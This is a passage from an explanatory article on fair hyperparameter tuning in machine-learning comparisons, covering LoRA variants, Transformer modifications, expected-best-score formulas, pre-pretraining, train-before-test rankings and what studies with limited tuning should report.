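A paper that used a learning rate of 0.0002 for both methods would report that PiSSA is 3 points better than LoRA, while one that used 0.0011 would report that it is 4 points worse. When each method is tuned separately, the difference is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was nearly 0.8 points for each method. For larger models, Lee and colleagues compared LoRA with only four variants. For Llama 2 7B, the spread between methods was 0.43 points on mathematics and 1.75 on programming. For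 the 13B model, it was 1.81 points on mathematics.

### What curvature explains about the best rates

Lee and colleagues attribute these different rates to the curvature of the loss at the start of training, which was much higher for PiSSA than for ordinary LoRA. The link also holds roughly for variants closer to ordinary LoRA. MiLoRA and Init[AB], which starts both matrices at random, had about twice the curvature of ordinary LoRA, and their best rates were 3.2 and 1.8 times lower, respectively.

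The starting values probably affect curvature through the product BA. In ordinary LoRA, changes to A have no effect at first. But if both matrices start with large values, a small change to either one alters the layer's output, and the loss changes more sharply.

However, curvature at the start of training doesn't fully explain what happens later. PiSSA's high curvature suggests it should fail first as the learning rate rises, but on Llama 2 7B it still scored 27.8% on mathematics and 26.9% on programming at a rate of 0.0011, while every other method collapsed on at least one of the two tasks. The analysis also can't distinguish DoRA from ordinary LoRA if both start with the same curvature. It gives researchers a good reason to sweep each method separately and a rough idea of where to look, but it can't replace the sweep.

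### Small differences that survive tuning

Some differences remained after tuning and depended on rank. With Gemma-3-1B, PiSSA scored up to 1.67 points below ordinary LoRA on mathematics at ranks of 32 or less, but moved slightly ahead at rank 128 and led by 0.33 points at rank 256. MiLoRA tended to do better at low ranks than at high ones. DoRA's largest gains came at rank 8, where it led by 1.1 points on mathematics and 0.95 on programming.

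With three runs per setting and standard deviations often around half a point, a lead of 0.33 could easily be luck. A difference of 1.67 is harder to dismiss, although it is the largest found in many comparisons. Someone who has to use a very low rank might reasonably try DoRA, but these results don't support calling any variant better than LoRA in general.

Batch size can create false gains even when researchers tune the learning rate. PiSSA and MiLoRA make opposite choices about which components to train, yet both papers reported improvements over LoRA on apparently identical benchmarks. Lee and Lee traced the contradiction to batch size by comparing the methods on Llama 2 7B. PiSSA beat MiLoRA with large batches but lost to it with small ones. The MiLoRA experiments had used smaller batches than the PiSSA experiments. When each method used its best batch size, ordinary LoRA beat both on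 mathematics.

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a larger independent study, reached a similar conclusion. It tested 20 variants in more than 3,000 experiments across 22 tasks in text generation, language understanding and image classification. LoRA and its variants were much more sensitive to the learning rate than to other settings, and well-tuned LoRA matched or beat most of the variants. Because different teams found this on different tasks, the result is unlikely to depend on one group's choice of benchmark.

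But He and colleagues say only "most", and neither study tested every variant. Lee and colleagues point to LoRA-One, which they did not test. It takes its starting values from the gradient of full fine-tuning, and its developers reported an improvement of about 2% on Llama models after a thorough sweep of learning rates. That would be about as large as the biggest differences between the tuned methods in Lee and colleagues' experiments. A variant could also be useful without raising accuracy on the new task, for example by preserving more of the model's earlier abilities.

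## What counts as fair tuning

Researchers who agree that a baseline should be tuned fairly can still disagree about what counts as fair. Suppose they fine-tune one model with two methods, P and Q, using the same four randomly drawn learning rates. P scores 62, 63, 61 and 60, and Q scores 40, 50, 60 and 70. Which method wins depends on which of four common standards of fairness they apply.

| Standard | Question it answers | Winner |
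|---|---|---|
| Same settings for both | Which does better in this exact recipe? | P at the first three rates, Q at the fourth |
| Same tuning budget for both | Which should someone choose who can afford n runs? | P for one run, Q for three or more |
| Each at its own best | Which can reach the higher score? | Q, by 70 to 63 among the rates tried |
| Each at its usual defaults | Which will do better for people who change nothing? | P, by 63 to 60, if the default is the second rate for P and the third for Q |

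All four answers are correct, but a study goes wrong when it uses one standard to support a claim that needs another, such as ranking methods by capability after running them all with the same settings.

### The case for shared settings

Researchers who tune each method separately must choose the search range, the number of runs and when to stop, and they can unintentionally favour their own method in each choice. Fixing one recipe in advance settles these choices before any results arrive. Sharing settings also saves compute, since trying 25 configurations for each of 40 methods would take 1,000 runs instead of 40.

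Robustness to the choice of settings is also a merit. If a method works only after a long search, everyone who uses it has to run that search, and developers of the largest models may be able to do only one full run. A new method that outperforms the baseline while using the baseline's settings does so despite a disadvantage.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) chose this standard deliberately. They reimplemented more than 40 published changes to the Transformer and pretrained each version with a recipe from T5, a Google model very similar to their 223-million-parameter baseline. They then fine-tuned the models for language understanding, summarisation and question answering, and separately trained each design to translate. Most of the changes did not meaningfully improve performance.

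They argued that truly useful improvements "should be reasonably hyperparameter-agnostic". They added that if poor settings explained the weak results, the settings should have suited at least a few of the methods by chance, yet very few methods did better than the baseline.

SwiGLU, a change to the layers between the attention steps, lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789. RMS normalisation, a simpler way of rescaling the internal signal, lowered it from 1.838 to 1.821 and made training faster. Both later became standard in models such as Llama.

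### Where shared settings mislead

The failures are harder to interpret. Narang and colleagues tried to improve one of them, the Universal Transformer, by tuning it. This model applies the same layer repeatedly, and after a short run its loss was 2.40, compared with 2.182 for the baseline. Only two of the 25 configurations they tried lowered the loss, and the better one reached 2.265, which removed 62% of the gap. Both applied the layer twice instead of 16 times and used a slightly larger model, which partly changes the method itself. This single case is also weak evidence about the dozens of other failures.

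The argument about luck is weak too, because the recipe suited the baseline from the start. Many of the changes that did help were small, or came from the codebase that Narang and colleagues used. We would expect this if methods help when their best settings are close to the shared ones. Narang and colleagues suspect instead that improvements depend on details of the implementation, and their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

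The researchers also used their discretion to switch two methods, Rezero and Fixup, to a different optimiser because they did much worse with the shared one. Both still performed worse than the baseline, but the paper gives no general rule for when a poorly performing method should get a different optimiser.

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind *LoRA Land*) repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 newer changes. The team trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens each, all with the same recipe, and compared average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. The baseline averaged 48.29%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points across three seeds. Six changes beat it by more than two standard deviations, but only Softpick and HybridNorm remained significant after a correction for testing 19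 changes. Even two may be too many, because a standard deviation estimated from three runs is very uncertain and HybridNorm's score came from a single run.

When Zhao and colleagues moved to 3 billion parameters with the same learning rate, training with HybridNorm failed on all three seeds. They attribute this to a known instability in deeper models when the learning rate peaks. If so, a lower rate is the obvious remedy, and they acknowledge that a retuned recipe might make the method stable. The failure shows that developers can't use HybridNorm in this recipe at this size without retuning, but not that the method stops helping.

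The other changes also looked better in the comparison at 3 billion parameters. All seven promising ones that finished training beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. But Zhao and colleagues ran the baseline only once at this size, so an unlucky seed could account for part of every lead.

Narang and colleagues reject tuning each method separately because it would bring back unequal tuning effort, the confound they wanted to remove. But shared settings replace it with another confound, because the recipe suits some methods better than others. Using a single recipe also can't show how robust a method is, because it tests each method with only one combination of settings. In their recommendations, they accept an alternative, which is to vary the settings and measure how much the results change.

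### The best score for a given budget

Under the second standard, every method gets the same number of tuning runs. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, showed how to use one random search to estimate the result for every smaller budget as well. Sort the B validation scores from the lowest, v(1), to the highest, v(B). The expected best score from n runs is then

E(n) = Σ v(i) · [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i−1)/B)ⁿ], summed over i = 1 to B

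The term (i/B)ⁿ is the chance that n random draws all come from the lowest i scores. Subtracting the same chance for i − 1 leaves the chance that v(i) is the best score drawn. With four scores and two draws, these chances are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, so the two methods from the opening example get

P: (1 × 60 + 3 × 61 + 5 × 62 + 7 × 63) / 16 = 62.1

Q: (1 × 40 + 3 × 50 + 5 × 60 + 7 × 70) / 16 = 61.3

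P has the higher expected score for a budget of one or two runs, and Q for three or more. However, the formula draws with replacement, so it can pick the same run twice, whereas a real search would produce a new one. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this makes the estimate too low on average for any budget above one run. Their correction averages the best score from every possible group of n different runs, so the weight of v(i) becomes C(i−1, n−1) / C(B, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

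| Runs | P, original formula | Q, original formula | P, corrected | Q, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5 | 55.0 | 61.5 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 62.1 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 63.3 |
| 3 | 62.4 | 64.4 | 62.8 | 67.5 |
| 4 | 62.6 | 66.2 | 63.0 | 70.0 |

With the correction, Q already leads at two runs. The correction matters more for Q because its scores vary more, so the original formula most underrates the methods that gain most from tuning. In a simulation based on real document-classification results, Tang and colleagues found that the original formula could reverse the order of two neural networks with 25 runs of each.

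Neither formula makes up for a small number of runs. Q's lead depends heavily on the single score of 70, and another four draws might not include a similar score. Resampling the observed runs, the usual way to calculate a confidence interval for these estimates, doesn't solve this problem. In Tang and colleagues' simulations with 50 runs, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time at a budget of 20.

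The best method can change with the tuning budget in practice too. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials of each of two methods for judging the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than 10 trials, while a convolutional neural network did better with larger budgets. Reporting only the best of 50 trials would lead a reader with time for five to choose the wrong method.

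The same number of runs can also take very different amounts of time. Dodge and colleagues compared three ways of representing words and measured the budget in time. Simple word vectors were best for budgets under two hours. Between about six hours and a day, it was better to use a pretrained language model called ELMo without changing its weights. With ten days, it was better to fine-tune ELMo as well.

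The search range matters as much as the number of runs. If researchers already know roughly where one method works, they can search a narrow range and find a good score quickly. The same number of runs is less likely to find good values for a method that has more settings, or for one that works well only in a narrow range, like Mamba. The number of runs also excludes any tuning done before the study.

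### Each method at its own best

Claims about capability require the third standard, and the re-evaluations of optimisers and LoRA variants mostly aimed for it. Nobody can confirm that a search has found the best settings, so researchers search until further runs stop improving the results.

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, automated such a search. Pre-pretraining means training a language model on artificial data before training it on ordinary text, in the hope that it learns useful skills such as keeping track of nested structure. The artificial data can be nested brackets, or it can come from neural cellular automata, which are grids of coloured cells that change step by step according to a randomly generated rule. Earlier work had reported that training on these grids lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by up to 8.6%.

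The gain disappeared in one experiment before any automated tuning. Stern and colleagues first reproduced the gain, at 5.4%, on a model with 400 million parameters. They then changed the standard deviation of the embeddings' random starting values from 1 to 0.02. This improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, and the two methods became indistinguishable. They had not retuned the amount of artificial data for the new starting values, so this result alone doesn't show how well pre-pretraining can do.

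In their main experiments, Stern and colleagues used a tuner called LLMTuna, in which the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 is given all the earlier trials and proposes the next settings. They ran a separate search for each method at each budget. A search had at most 30 trials and ended early if five proposals in a row failed to lower the loss by more than 0.001 bits per byte. They then trained the best configuration with three seeds.

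Part of the claimed gain remained. When pre-pretraining got extra computing power on top of the ordinary training, it still helped models later trained on only 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, but with a billion tokens it no longer helped once both methods used their best starting values. When both methods had the same total computing power, pre-pretraining on artificial data never predicted text better than ordinary training. The table shows the losses at the smallest of three budgets in the experiments where text was plentiful.

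| Artificial data | None | 1% of compute | 5% of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training only | 0.9794 | – | – |
| Brackets | – | 0.9802 | 0.9828 |
| Cellular automata | – | 0.9803 | 0.9830 |

The differences at 1% are smaller than 0.001, the improvement that the searches treated as negligible, so incomplete tuning could explain them. The choice of tuner could matter even more. When Stern and colleagues tested LLMTuna against a standard Bayesian search on the 1% cellular automata configuration, the Bayesian search's loss was 0.0028 higher after 30 trials. Pre-pretraining, which lost to ordinary training, also had eight settings to tune within the 30-trial limit, while ordinary training had only four. But pre-pretraining did not win at any of the three budgets, and at the two smaller ones a larger share of artificial data made the loss worse, which is harder to explain by incomplete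 tuning.

Stern and colleagues also discussed the work with two developers of the cellular automata method, who suggested trying a second optimiser for the artificial data. The second optimiser improved the pre-pretraining results in the experiments with extra compute. Asking the developers of the losing method for advice takes little effort and can find settings that a general search might miss.

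### Defaults

The fourth standard gives each method the settings that a typical user would choose, usually the developers' recommendation or the software's default. It suits someone who is deciding what to install and doesn't plan to tune it. Under this standard, developers deserve credit for the work they put into their defaults, because users benefit from it.

However, the result depends on whose defaults the study uses. Embeddings start with a standard deviation of 1 by default in PyTorch, the software behind most language models, and 0.02 in Hugging Face's widely used version of Llama. Stern and colleagues compared these two values, so a test of pre-pretraining at default settings would have found a gain of 5.4% with one and almost none with the other. A study that uses this standard therefore needs to name the software and its version, and explain why the software's users are typical.

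The equivalent for whole models is to test them as released. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) calls the result "deployment-ready performance" and distinguishes it from a model's potential, which is what it can achieve after adaptation. People who will use a model as released need to know its deployment-ready performance, while those who plan to fine-tune it need to know its potential.

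### Fine-tuning every model on the same task first

A model's score without fine-tuning partly reflects how much it has already been trained for the task. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025; first released in 2024) examines practices such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining. Unlike contamination, these practices don't require the test questions themselves to be in the training data, and the researchers consider them acceptable or at least unavoidable. But they can make one model look more capable than another that has merely had less of this training.

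They tested 56 models on MMLU and GSM8K and fitted accuracy A to

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is pretraining compute, c is the point where models start to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. That lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. After every model had trained on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions or 600,000 mathematics problems, the difference was about half a point on each benchmark and no longer significant.

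Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned some copies of the older models and left others untouched. The fine-tuned copies led by about 9 and 22 points, but training both groups further removed the leads. In the second, on two other benchmarks, newer models had almost no advantage when completing a text, but led by more than 11 points when the same questions were multiple choice. Memorised answers would probably have helped in both formats, so the newer models had more likely learned to handle multiple-choice questions.

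All 56 models were fine-tuned with the same standard settings. Settings that suited the older models better could have produced the same result, so the researchers varied the settings to check for this bias and found none.

Zhang and colleagues extended the approach, which they call train-before-test, to 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned every model separately on each of 24 benchmarks. They compared the rankings from two benchmarks using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Fine-tuning raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks on average ranked 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Putting five examples in the prompt, a weaker form of preparation, raised the average τ only to 0.61.

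Train-before-test gives models equal access to task data, but the training settings can still suit some models better than others. Zhang and colleagues tried the same three learning rates for each model and benchmark (0.00001, 0.00002 and 0.00005) and kept the one with the best validation score. Every model therefore got the same amount of tuning, but over a narrow range. They used LoRA with an α of 32. With the same α, O'Neill and colleagues found that a rate of 0.001 worked best, which is 20 times the highest rate Zhang and colleagues tried. Even allowing for the mostly shorter runs in O'Neill and colleagues' study, the three rates were probably too low for some models.

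Random tuning errors would make the rankings agree less, so they can't explain why the rankings agreed more. A systematic error could, because if low learning rates held back the same models on every benchmark, the rankings would agree and still be wrong. But one result suggests that this isn't the main explanation. Zhang and colleagues also ranked the models that hadn't been instruction-tuned by how well they predicted new text before any fine-tuning. That ranking can't depend on the fine-tuning settings, yet it agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (average τ of 0.78).

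But much of the agreement comes from differences in size. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, τ rose only from 0.19 to 0.28, so even after fine-tuning, two benchmarks ranked only 64% of model pairs the same way, compared with 50% for random rankings. Three learning rates are probably enough to show that a model with 14 billion parameters has more potential than one with a billion. Researchers choosing between two models of similar size need a wider sweep for each.

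## What a study that could not tune should report

Many researchers can't run a wide sweep for every model. They can still publish sound results if they limit each claim to what their runs support and use any extra runs where a tuning mistake would most distort the results.

### Claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | What an untuned study may say | Smallest extra experiment that supports more |
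|---|---|---|
| The model can do at least X | The model reaches its score, minus the sampling margin, on new questions from this task | None for the bound itself; two more learning rates may raise it |
| A beats B | A scored higher than B with these settings | Sweep B's learning rate and check that A still leads |
| Ability grows with size | Scores rose with size under this recipe | Sweep the smallest model to support the direction, and the largest too to support the rate |
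| The model can't do X | This run did not get the model to do X | Sweep the learning rate and number of epochs, then check that the same procedure recovers a known hidden ability in a similar model |

Only the first claim needs no tuning, as long as the researchers didn't pick the run by its test score and the test has no leaked answers or shortcuts.

A claim that capability grows with size implies that the smallest model performs worst, so that model needs the careful sweep. The estimated rate of growth depends on the results for both the smallest and largest models. If the smallest model's reducible loss is 10% too high and the largest model's is correct, the exponent is too high by ln 1.1 divided by the logarithm of the size ratio. That is 0.04 for a tenfold range of sizes and 0.02 for a hundredfold range. A wider range therefore makes the exponent less sensitive to tuning errors. Lourie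 and colleagues also expect a few well-separated sizes to be far more informative than many similar ones.

The claim that a model can't do something is the hardest to support, because it requires both a hyperparameter sweep and a stress test on something like a password-locked model.

### Five cheap checks

These checks concentrate on the learning rate, which usually matters more in fine-tuning than any other setting.

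1. Sweep the smallest and largest models. Start with the shared rate, one about three times lower and one about three times higher. If the two models do best at different rates, interpolate on a logarithmic scale to get rates for the sizes in between.
2. Check that the best rate lies inside the range. If the highest or lowest rate wins, try the next one beyond it, and continue until the score falls.
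3. Sweep the model that is losing the comparison. If it overtakes the other model, sweep that one as well.
4. Retrain one model with settings that suit another. The transfer regret gives an idea of how much damage shared settings can do in this study. The sweeps may already include this run.
5. Calculate how large a tuning gap would overturn the result. If A leads B by Δ points and the sampling margin on that difference is m, the claim that A is better survives as long as B's tuning gap exceeds A's by less than Δ − m.

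The sweeps in *ltzGLUE*, the Luxembourgish benchmark, show why the second check matters. The researchers ran a search for each of 48 model-task pairs, using the same four learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.00008, and two values each for batch size, epochs, weight decay and warmup. Each search could try up to 30 of the 64 possible combinations.

The best learning rate was at one end of the range in about 30 of the 48 searches. Chance alone would put half of them there, but the pattern is clearer for individual models. For XLM-R, an older multilingual model, the lowest rate was best on six of the eight tasks. For the two models that the team had pretrained itself, the highest rate, 0.00008, was best in 14 of 16 searches, so they might well have scored higher with a higher rate. Both scored below mmBERT, another multilingual model, on six tasks, and trying one higher rate would have tested whether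 that ranking would hold.

*(Mis)Fitting* recommends fixing the learning rate in a scaling study, or changing it with model size by a fixed formula, which seems to contradict the first check. Li and her co-authors recommend this because their fits were less stable when they swept the rate. They suspect that the grid missed the true best rate by a different amount at each size, which added noise, but they lacked the resources to test this fully.

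Porian and colleagues' reproduction of Kaplan's method showed that a stable fit can still have the wrong slope, so using one learning rate for every model size is risky. A formula that sets the rate by size is better if it comes from sweeps on the models in question. Sweeping only the smallest and largest models and interpolating between them gives such a formula with little compute.

Researchers who can run a random search can also check whether it went far enough. Lourie and colleagues treat the loss surface near the best settings as a quadratic with added noise, and derive the distribution that losses from random configurations should follow there. If the losses don't fit that distribution, the search probably missed the optimum. For post-norm Transformers, which are hard to tune, only the very best runs fit the distribution, and a second cluster of runs remained at a worse loss.

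This check took at least 128 runs per size, but it needs little compute in pretraining because the models can be tiny. Using small models reduces compute less when fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, because compute then grows only roughly in proportion to model size.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers fine-tune five models from one family, with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters. They use a learning rate of 0.0003, which an earlier paper had tuned for the 1B model. The 8B model scores 62% and the 16B model 60%, so extra size seems to stop helping beyond 8B. The table shows validation accuracy for these five runs and seven more.

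| Model | 0.00003 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 (shared) | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | – | 42 | 44 | 43 |
| 2B | – | – | 51 | – |
| 4B | – | – | 57 | – |
| 8B | 61 | 64 | 62 | – |
| 16B | 66 | 68 | 60 | 41 |

The researchers start with the 1B and 16B models, trying one learning rate on either side of the shared one. The 1B model does best at the shared rate. The 16B model reaches 68% at 0.0001, the lowest rate so far, so they also try 0.00003. The score falls to 66%, so the best rate is inside the range they tested.

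The 8B model is now losing, so they sweep its learning rate too. Its score improves to 64% at 0.0001 and drops to 61% at 0.00003. The sweeps already cover the fourth check, because they include each model's result at the other's best learning rate. The 16B model loses 8 points at the 1B model's best rate, while the 1B model loses only 2 points at the 16B model's best rate.

Next, they train the 8B and 16B models with two more seeds each at their best learning rates. On 2,000 test questions, the 16B model averages 67.6% and the 8B model 63.9%, a lead of 3.7 points. The one-sided 95% sampling margin on the difference is about 2.5 points, so the true lead with these settings is at least about 1.2 points. The claim that the 16B model is better would be in doubt if tuning the batch size, rank and other settings helped the 8B model by at least 1.2 points more than the 16B model. The researchers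 can't rule this out, but they can report the 1.2-point threshold.

Finally, they interpolate rates of about 0.00023 for the 2B model and 0.00017 for the 4B model and retrain both. The 2B model stays at 51% and the 4B model rises to 58%. Accuracy now increases with each step up in model size, and the apparent limit at 8B is gone.

This takes 18 runs: the original five, seven for the sweeps, four for the extra seeds and two at interpolated rates. Trying six rates with three seeds on every model would take 90. The saving in compute is a little smaller than the saving in runs, because most of the extra runs use the two largest models. If compute is proportional to model size, the 18 runs use as much as 151 runs of the 1B model, which is 27% of the 558 needed for the full sweep.

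### What to disclose

A reader can judge how far to trust a comparison only if the paper gives:

- the source of the settings, and the model, training method, batch size and rank for which somebody tuned them
- every value tried for each setting, and which value won
- the number of runs for each model, including pilot runs and runs that the researchers discarded
- the data and the metric they used to choose between runs
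- the number of seeds and the spread between them
- any signs of underfitting, such as a training loss that was still falling, very few updates, a best rate at the end of the range, or a model that did worse after fine-tuning than before.

If researchers also publish the score of every run in a sweep, readers can calculate the expected best score for a smaller tuning budget.

*ltzGLUE* covers most of this list. It gives the ranges, the winning values, the number of runs, the use of validation data for selection, and the spread over three seeds. The team warns that the winning values may not be optimal, and the published table shows why, since readers can see how many of the winning learning rates were at the end of the range.

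Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, reported much weaker tuning and then tested whether it mattered. Their method trains a model on tasks with many valid answers, such as predicting people's opinions, so that its outputs cover the whole range. They lightly tuned the settings on Gemma-3-12B, using held-out training tasks, and reused them unchanged for a Llama and a Qwen model. After the main experiments, they suspected that the models were underfit, especially Llama and Qwen.

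The small number of updates makes this plausible. The training tasks contain about 38,800 sequences, so one pass in batches of 2,048 gives only 19 updates. Sorensen and colleagues retrained the models with smaller batches, which give more updates. The table shows averages over the three models. Accuracy and loss are for multiple-choice tasks, relative to the original settings. The last column counts distinct valid answers among 100 outputs when the prompt contained only a task description.

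| Batch size | Updates (approximate) | Relative accuracy | Relative loss | Distinct valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 (original) | 19 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 36.7 |
| 1,024 | 38 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 43.5 |
| 512 | 76 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 44.8 |
| 256 | 152 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 45.9 |

More updates improved accuracy and variety but made the loss worse, so the best settings depend on the metric. Researchers should therefore say which metric they used to choose their settings.

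Rerunning the training with batches of 512 changed some comparisons substantially. On predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer, the Gemma model trained with the new method originally scored 38.6%, below the 44.6% of Google's own instruction-tuned version. In the rerun it scored 48.9%, above Google's version. On predicting flight preferences, the rerun cut the Llama model's deficit against its pretrained version from 8.6 points to 1.1. But on a set of opinion questions, the rerun raised Gemma's loss from 2.47, slightly better than the pretrained model's 2.50, to 3.53, which is much worse.

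The largest gain in accuracy was on Gemma, the only model whose settings the researchers had tuned. Light tuning therefore doesn't guarantee good settings even for the model it was done on. The rerun's scores at batch size 512 may be slightly inflated, because Sorensen and colleagues singled out that size after seeing these results. But they kept the original results in the main text and published the rerun in an appendix, including the results that got worse, so readers can see how much each comparison depends on batch size.

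### Existing standards

Reporting in scaling studies is often incomplete. *(Mis)Fitting* surveyed 51 papers. Of these, 40 described their training setup, 29 described their evaluation and 28 described how they fitted the curve. Only 19 provided analysis code, and 17 provided scores or model checkpoints. Without the scores, other researchers can't test how much the conclusion depends on a few badly tuned models.

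The survey also contains a checklist for future papers. Researchers should explain how they chose hyperparameters such as the optimiser, learning-rate schedule and batch size, and whether these change with scale. They should also report the number and sizes of the models, how they counted parameters, which runs they dropped from the fit, and how they checked the resulting law. Answers to these questions would have exposed most of the problems in Kaplan's setup. But a paper that used one recipe at every size can answer them all truthfully, so a completed checklist is not evidence of good tuning. The checklist also omits the number of tuning runs per model and whether the best values were inside the range searched.

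Rules for evaluating dangerous capabilities set a higher standard, since these evaluations often need to show that a model lacks an ability. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers who sign the code to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimise under-elicitation, according to the summary of the relevant appendix in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The methods must also match what people trying to misuse the model could do, and how the developer expects people to use it. The institute's examples include fine-tuning, tools, scaffolding, prompt engineering and adjusting the computation a model uses when answering.

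One fine-tuning run with borrowed settings would hardly meet that standard, because anyone trying to misuse an open model could run a sweep. But the summary doesn't specify how many settings a developer has to try, so what counts as "state-of-the-art" is largely a matter of judgement.

The code doesn't apply to most fine-tuning studies. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, people who drafted the safety chapter say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the Act's systemic-risk obligations. A university group that reports a low score on a hazardous task has no such obligations, but if it concludes that the model lacks the ability, it needs the same kind of evidence as a large developer.

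### A limitations paragraph

If the researchers in the worked example had stopped after five runs and written "results are lower bounds", every score would have been a valid bound once they subtracted the sampling margin. Their readers would still have been likely to conclude that models stop improving at 8B. They would not have known that the shared rate suited the 1B model and cost the 16B model 8 points. After the extra runs, the researchers could write this instead:

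> We fine-tuned all five models at a learning rate of 0.0003, which an earlier paper had tuned for the 1B model. We then tried learning rates spaced about a factor of three apart for the 1B, 8B and 16B models, using three, three and four runs respectively, and chose the best by validation accuracy. None of the best rates was at either end of the range we tried. Tuning raised validation accuracy over the shared rate by 0, 2 and 8 points respectively. For the 2B and 4B models we tried only the shared rate and one interpolated rate, so their scores may be further below their best. We used three seeds for the 8B and 16B models and one for the others, and did not tune batch size, rank or number of epochs. The 16B model leads the 8B model by 3.7 points on the test set, with a sampling margin of 2.5 points. That lead could no longer exceed the sampling margin if tuning the remaining settings helped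 the 8B model by at least 1.2 points more than the 16B model. We make no claim about how fast accuracy grows with size, or about what any of these models cannot learn to do.
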